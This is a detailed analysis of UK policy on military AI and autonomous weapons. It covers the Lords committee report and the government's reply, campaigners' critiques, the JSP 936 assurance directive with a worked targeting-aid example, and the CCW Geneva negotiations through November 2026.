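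**Nuclear command.** The committee feared that AI would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, that an attacker might corrupt its data, and that officials might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact. It asked the government to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The government promised to keep "human political control" of British nuclear weapons and urged other nuclear states to do the same. That promise covers who decides to launch, but it would still allow software to filter the warnings a prime minister relied on, which was part of what worried the committee. Lisvane acknowledged in the debate that AI might also make those warnings more accurate.

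The clearest change concerned the ethics panel. The committee said it had not yet found the transparency the government spoke of, and asked for the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, with an annual report. By the April debate, the ministry had published the terms of reference, the membership and the minutes of all six meetings. It said only that it was looking at options for the annual report.

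The committee also wanted the panel to consider autonomous weapons and the use of the principles in armed conflict. The government replied that the panel's terms of reference already covered "the full span of principles, policies and frameworks" for ethical AI. But its 2022 policy stated that the panel took no part in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons. The panel may have been allowed to discuss the subject, but the ministry had not used the panel for that purpose.

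The government said that it could not easily separate spending on AI from the cost of larger systems, just as nobody could put a price on the AI in a smartphone. Stevens agreed and thought the request for annual figures was misguided. Minto nonetheless gave the House figures of more than £54 million for AI research in the previous financial year, £115 million over three years, and perhaps £400 million for activities beyond research. The ministry could evidently produce estimates, though not the regular statistics that would show a trend.

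On parliamentary scrutiny, the government pointed to the evidence and private briefings it had given the inquiry. Lisvane complained that the government had made no effort to show how accountability would work in future. A later Commons report on defence AI did not cover autonomous weapons because the committee had decided not to duplicate the Lords' work.

### Disagreement among the peers

Lisvane gave the government's reply "two cheers so far". Other committee members disagreed with each other more than their unanimous-sounding report suggests. Lord Mitchell called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong" and said the government had ignored a request for a way to keep the report up to date. Browne returned to the definition and compared the ministry's position to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret.

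Houghton worried about the opposite danger and, speaking personally, asked the minister to promise that the government would not "allow undue caution to inhibit progress". He thought that armed forces like Britain's already regulated lethal force remarkably well, and that some of the expert witnesses had turned a practical problem of managing a battlefield into "an ethical challenge of Gordian complexity". He argued that British forces should not go without the benefits of autonomy while wars in Ukraine and Gaza showed what they might face. He still considered the need to preserve human agency perhaps the committee's most important finding. Houghton declared advisory roles with three companies interested in military AI, including Thales.

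Lord Hamilton, a former defence minister, had signed the report but now said he did not fully support its section on international law. He was certain that states would not agree to tighten the rules.

Earl Attlee, who was not on the committee, gave an example that shows why both camps had a case. A drone finds an enemy armoured unit parked in the open, with the crews sitting around campfires some way off. An officer who has read that enemy morale is collapsing would realise that these soldiers have given up and that it would be wrong to attack them. A drone might detect only the tanks. But if the enemy jams the radio link, the officer cannot intervene, and an army fighting for survival will be under great pressure to let the drone decide whether to attack. Attlee concluded that governments would find it almost impossible to prevent full autonomy in such a war. His example also shows that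 fully autonomous drones could attack soldiers whom an officer would have spared.

### The campaigners' case

Drone Wars UK regarded the committee as cautious. Its *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) described the committee's members as "drawn entirely from the core of the UK's political and security establishment" and the conclusions as "hardly radical", but found many of the recommendations useful. The government ended its reply by claiming that "Proceed with caution" mirrored its own approach, a claim Drone Wars UK considered typical of the whole reply.

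Their strongest argument is that the ministry largely checks itself. Military lawyers review new weapons, and when Browne asked for the results to be published, Cartlidge cited national security. The ministry decides what human involvement suits each weapon. An official chairs its ethics panel, which can only advise, and its own laboratory supplies the science. Each safeguard may work well, but people outside the ministry have to take that on trust. The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign made much the same complaint in 2022.

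Article 36 wants international rules specific enough for an outsider to apply. The rules would ban weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can meaningfully control. Users of other autonomous weapons would have to understand what triggers an attack and limit where and for how long the weapon operates. UNA-UK has pressed the government for years to support negotiations on such rules. The government answers that humanitarian law already forbids unlawful attacks. This does not fully address the campaigners' case, because the law requires commanders to keep attacks proportionate but gives designers no limit on how many hours a weapon may search before the commander's judgement is out of date.

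Witnesses from Stop Killer Robots told the committee that their objections did not apply to Phalanx, although it fires without a human choosing each target. Hamilton thought this exposed a weakness in the campaign. But the exception is consistent with the rule they want against targeting people, which would still allow a gun that shoots at missiles. It does mean that the term "killer robots" is a poor guide to which weapons the campaign would prohibit.

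The committee did not side entirely with the campaigners. It found the whole debate "bedevilled by the pursuit of agendas and a lack of understanding", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*.

### Can a developer of autonomy advise on its limits?

In *Off the Leash*, a 2018 report on military drones, Drone Wars UK argued that the ministry was promising not to develop armed drones that could choose their own targets, while funding research, some of it through Dstl, that could lead to them. If that is right, Dstl has a stake in the rules it advises on, because a strict limit on autonomy could end some of its own projects. The ministry funds those projects and is also Dstl's main customer.

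The charge is plausible, but it should be judged separately for different kinds of advice. Some of the advice concerns facts, such as how often a recognition system mistakes a bus for a tank or how it behaves when its link fails. People who have built and broken these systems are likely to know the answers, and the committee wanted more of them. It warned that the ministry paid AI specialists about half what companies offered, and asked for enough qualified staff to examine suppliers' claims. Lisvane said in an Army Technology interview, also carried by Airforce Technology, that the ministry needed this capacity either in-house or on contract. Officials without such expertise would have to rely on the manufacturer, which has a more direct interest in the answer than Dstl does. Government scientists can also see classified work that most academics cannot.

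Building drones gives nobody special authority on how much risk to civilians is acceptable, or on whether a machine should ever select a person as a target. Technical and ethical advice also overlap, because a scientist who presents control as a problem of good design makes some answers look more reasonable than others. Boardman and McNeish's emphasis on control before an attack fits the ministry's policy well, though they did not think a human presence was enough by itself.

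Taddeo's testimony to the inquiry is one piece of evidence against a simple charge of capture. Dstl funds her fellowship. She told the committee that vague definitions let unscrupulous states build autonomous weapons without calling them that, and she urged the government to adopt "a definition that is realistic, that is technologically and scientifically grounded". The government refused, so Dstl's funding had not secured her agreement with the ministry. But Taddeo is an academic and can disagree in public. A Dstl employee would normally give the same advice in private, and outsiders could not tell whether the ministry had ignored it or never received it.

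Ramchurn proposed a separate body, with its own funding and authority, to work alongside the ministry and inform the public. Browne compared this with bioethics, where governments had funded research into the ethics of a new science as it developed, and regulators later grew out of that research. Such a body could leave the engineering to Dstl and question the assumptions behind it, if its members could see the relevant secret material. The government said in February 2024 that it was examining how far independent experts could consider sensitive cases, and Minto told the Lords in April that this work was continuing.

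## From principles to binding rules, and the Geneva talks to November 2026

The 2022 principles gave project teams aims but no procedure for meeting them. JSP 936, the MoD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), added that procedure in November 2024. Ministry staff must follow it as they would any employer's rules, but it is not law and the ministry can change it. Meanwhile, states in Geneva were drafting elements of an instrument that might eventually bind governments. The UK praised the draft but did not join the states that declared it ready for negotiation.

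JSP 936 covers AI from object recognition in surveillance footage to language models in human resources, but excludes everyday tools such as search engines. It doesn't list permitted or forbidden systems. The MoD holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and thinks it "much more likely" than not that a team could deliver any given concept responsibly. Article 36 wants rules based on what a system does, such as a ban on weapons that target people, however well built.

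The directive also brings back much of the 2017 definition of an autonomous system, but without the condition that the machine understand intent. The definition matters less than it did in 2017 because the directive's requirements apply to AI at every level of autonomy.

### A targeting aid under JSP 936

Suppose the Army wants a targeting aid that searches drone footage, marks vehicles it classifies as enemy armour and ranks them. An operator then decides whether to order an attack.

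Each major organisation in the ministry, including the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Project heads must tell this officer about any medium- or high-risk system. The officer makes sure that people with the right skills hold clearly defined roles. The Army's executive board sends the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

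Below the senior officer, the project must name the people who answer for each contribution to the result, such as the correctness of the training data, so the operator is not the only person to blame if the aid wrongly marks a bus. If another organisation takes over the aid, its own senior officer must understand and accept the risk. If the Army moves the aid from Europe to a desert, the team must review how people control it and who is accountable. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements like these and "should" for recommended practice, such as having an ethics manager and an independent check on a large project.

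The team must take legal advice at the start and identify everyone the aid could affect, including civilians and the people it may help to target. It then rates the ethical risk by combining how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. The rating determines who can approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
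| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, here the Army, which may delegate |

AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, merits "special attention". But under the directive, such a project goes to the ministry's AI policy unit only if its risk rating is high enough to need top-level ownership, so a project rated too low could miss that referral.

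The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. If the team treats the operator's check as a safeguard and lowers the rating from severe to moderate, the Army can approve the aid itself. But Ramchurn had warned the Lords that people who rely on automation grow complacent. If operators accept nearly everything the aid marks, the true risk is still severe, and the Second Permanent Secretary may never see the project. According to UNA-UK, speakers at a Westminster roundtable in 2025 agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control.

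### What the team has to prove

The MoD accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a trained model made a particular decision. It relies instead on tests of how the whole system performs. The team first defines the operating conditions for which it designed the aid, for example daylight footage of European farmland from a certain range of heights. It then has to produce evidence at several stages:

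- It keeps separate footage for training, for its own tests and for verification by a different team, and records where all of it came from.
- It tests the aid across the chosen conditions, including their limits and realistic awkward cases, such as a tank half hidden by trees.
- It demonstrates that the aid behaves safely outside those conditions. In snow, for instance, the aid might report that it cannot classify a vehicle.
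- After retraining, it tests old abilities as well as new ones, because a model can lose the former while gaining the latter.
- Once the aid is in service, staff monitor its performance and surroundings, and must withdraw it if it behaves outside acceptable bounds.

None of this sets a minimum level of performance. The team sets performance targets and shows that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that suits the risk. If the aid replaces human judgement, the team may be able to argue that it performs no worse than the people who did the job before. One error rate could hardly suit both a missile and a payroll tool, but the people responsible for a project have a lot of say in how well its system must perform.

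In 2022 the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign complained that the policy mentioned no limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate. The directive partly addresses this by requiring teams to limit a system's behaviour, for example by area, time or function. A team developing the circling weapon would have to limit it somehow, but could still propose a search of three hours or thirty.

At the Westminster roundtable, Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, raised criticisms that JSP 936 paid too little attention to protecting civilians and that the ministry had been unclear about whom it consulted. The directive does require teams to assess the effects on civilians and minimise unnecessary physical harm. But it requires them to weigh harm to civilians against benefits, and sets no limit on that harm.

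In its cover note, the MoD calls much of the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. A team that cannot comply should understand the risk this creates and plan how to reach compliance. The framework for rating ethical risk was due in a second part, so in November 2024 teams had to work from provisional guidance.

### Dstl's part in the directive and its guidance

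JSP 936 does not name Dstl. A director general at the ministry owns the document, and the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the Defence AI Centre manage it. The MoD wants training data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and in a footnote credits these four tests to a 2021 paper by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson on assuring machine learning. Rob Ashmore worked at Dstl, so a Dstl scientist's published research helped to shape a requirement, whether or not Dstl advised on the draft.

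The tests are useful because a data set can pass one and fail another. Footage that mirrors the real world may contain a thousand lorries for every missile launcher, and a model trained on it may never learn to recognise the launcher. To balance the data, the team would include a higher proportion of launchers than it expects to encounter.

Dstl must also follow the directive, which applies to research at every stage. The MoD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the first yearly statements from Responsible AI Senior Officers, lists Dstl among the 17 organisations with such an officer.

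The same report refers readers to a short Dstl guide, *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, one of the laboratory's "Biscuit Books". The MoD defines assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument, so that decision-makers know how much confidence to place in a system. The developer of the targeting aid must therefore explain why good test results justify trusting it in the conditions where soldiers will use it, not just report the results. Too little assurance could put an unsafe system into service, but waiting too long could deprive the forces of a useful one.

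Dstl also collaborated on the AI Ethics Playing Cards, an online tool that uses a question on each card to prompt project teams to discuss the five principles. The card on law, *What legal considerations must I be aware of*, tells developers to consult lawyers when a project begins and whenever a new risk or a significant change arises. It covers data protection and procurement as well as weapons reviews, and warns that a team that looks only for a technical solution will run into legal limits later.

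Developers use the cards to prompt thought and discussion, and nobody has to pass or sign anything. According to a disclaimer, the cards do not replace the risk assessment in JSP 936. The law card misleadingly lists the "prohibition of fully autonomous lethal systems" directly after compliance with arms treaties, although this prohibition is British policy and is not in any treaty. A developer could also read this wording as stricter than the policy, under which limits set in advance may count as enough human involvement.

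### The senior officers' report of October 2025

The MoD said its responsible AI work was at a "formative stage". Most organisations had included AI in their strategies and knew where they were using it. More than half had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. A minority reported not yet using AI.

The biggest problem, which every senior officer raised, was a shortage of qualified and experienced staff. In some organisations, technical experts supported the senior officer on top of their normal jobs. Some bodies did not know enough about AI to be demanding customers, contract terms were inconsistent, and suppliers varied in ability. Guidance on applying the directive to particular uses was also unfinished. These gaps affect the targeting aid, because independent verification is of little use unless the organisation has someone competent to do it. The Lords committee had warned about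 the staff shortage two years earlier.

The MoD nevertheless concluded that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity". Outsiders have little evidence to check this against, because the report does not give the number of projects at each risk rating or any example of a project that an official refused or halted. The senior officers were also assessing their own organisations, and they faced pressure to avoid governance that was "overly bureaucratic", as the Army put it in a statement quoted in the report.

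### The British case in Geneva

In its 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the UK repeated that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It added that autonomous systems might improve compliance by giving commanders better and faster information.

The submission repeated that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons, and defined them as weapons that operate "without context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. The UK judges for itself what involvement is appropriate, so the statement is close to a promise not to have weapons it considers unacceptable. The definition is wider than the one in Cartlidge's answer to the Lords, under which a fully autonomous gun would have to switch itself on, but it is no easier for outsiders to check whether the UK has such weapons.

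The UK was more precise about responsibility. Campaigners had worried in 2020 that the UK's emphasis on a weapon's whole life would draw attention away from operations. The UK now wrote that this approach did not shift accountability from commanders to developers. It said developers must supply a system the user can rely on, and operators and commanders are accountable for it once it is in service.

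The UK wanted the talks to stay in the CCW, where decisions need consensus, because it thought rules should apply to all the countries likely to build these weapons. It asked the Group of Governmental Experts for an authoritative statement of how the law applies, with norms and technical standards. It also promoted the 2023 draft articles again, and resubmitted them in 2025 with the United States and nine other countries, as Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows.

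### The rolling text

By then the Group was working on a different document. In 2023 states had asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or something weaker. From 2024 the Dutch chair put forward a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it session by session.

On 5 September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. France, Germany and twelve other NATO members joined the statement, but the UK did not. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted the statement as a working paper that November and listed 44 supporters, again without the UK.

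Richard Moyes of Article 36, who also sat on the MoD's ethics panel, criticised the British absence in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025). In May the UK had helped lead a joint statement in New York that called the CCW the "best opportunity" for progress. Moyes thought the statement's real purpose was to keep states from discussing the weapons anywhere else. He recalled that the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, had told the UN in 2024 that militaries were deploying AI "without agreed rules". He argued that a government that held both views should have supported negotiations in its preferred forum. He called the joint statement "a very low level of ask" and blamed the "knee-jerk anxiety" of British officials.

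British opposition to a new treaty does not fully explain the absence, since the statement called for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying whether it would be legally binding. Moyes had reservations about the text because it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, but he still thought it worth negotiating.

The United Kingdom (2025) came closest to giving an answer in a working paper it submitted in November. It called the rolling text "the best opportunity for this group to fulfill its mandate" and said the text had markedly improved the discussions. But it wanted to use the text for "further discussions and deliberations", particularly on how to characterise the weapons and apply humanitarian law, and it noted that the mandate left plenty of time. The UK seems to have thought the draft promising but unfinished. It may also have wanted to stay close to the United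 States, its partner on the draft articles, though the paper does not give this as a reason.

The UK added that members of its delegation had taken part in the Group since it began. It did not name them or say whether any were scientists. The United Nations (2025) list of participants for that month's meeting of CCW states includes nobody from Dstl, unlike the 2019 list for the expert group. This is only weak evidence that Dstl had stopped attending the talks, because the November meeting dealt only with administrative and procedural matters, as the UK complained, and a scientist would have had little to do there.

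By December 2025 the Group had provisional consensus on some wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The British government had refused to give the Lords a similar definition for fear that it would become the starting point for a ban. The UK could accept the Geneva wording partly because nothing was final until states had agreed on everything.

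### The road to the Review Conference

Support for negotiations grew during 2026. By 4 September, Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, had counted 76 states in favour, including a majority (70) of the CCW's parties (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Some of these states had not yet called for a legally binding instrument. Automated Decision Research also recorded between five and nine British interventions at the March session, which made the UK one of the more active delegations, but this figure doesn't show what the UK argued for.

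The Group adopted its final report on 4 September, and the decision passed to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. Both bodies decide by consensus, so there is no British vote to examine. The UK evidently did not block the report, which Løvold (2026) described as heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. A clear majority still supported a proposal that week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's tally at the halfway point. Løvold described how delegates then weakened the proposal in closed sessions to win over Russia and the United States. By Friday night the "protocol" had become an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two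 on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three.

On 21 November states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have two years to propose rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The Group's 2022 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Its task advanced to elements of an instrument in 2023, and now to the instrument itself. But any state can still block agreement on what the instrument contains and whether it is binding.

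Løvold's account of the final night does not mention the UK. The UK joined the consensus, which shows that it could accept the last draft but not which earlier drafts it had supported or opposed. The outcome fits what the UK had asked for, since the talks stay in the CCW and keep the consensus rule. That rule is meant to bring in every likely maker of autonomous weapons, but it also let Russia remove the word "negotiate" against the wishes of most of the states present. Fourteen months earlier, Moyes had thought a veto by Russia, the United States or others close to likely. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would now have to work outside the CCW, which the UK has long resisted.

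Nine days later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham warned about AI that might soon improve itself without human direction, which is a different danger from a drone choosing its target. The UK will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.
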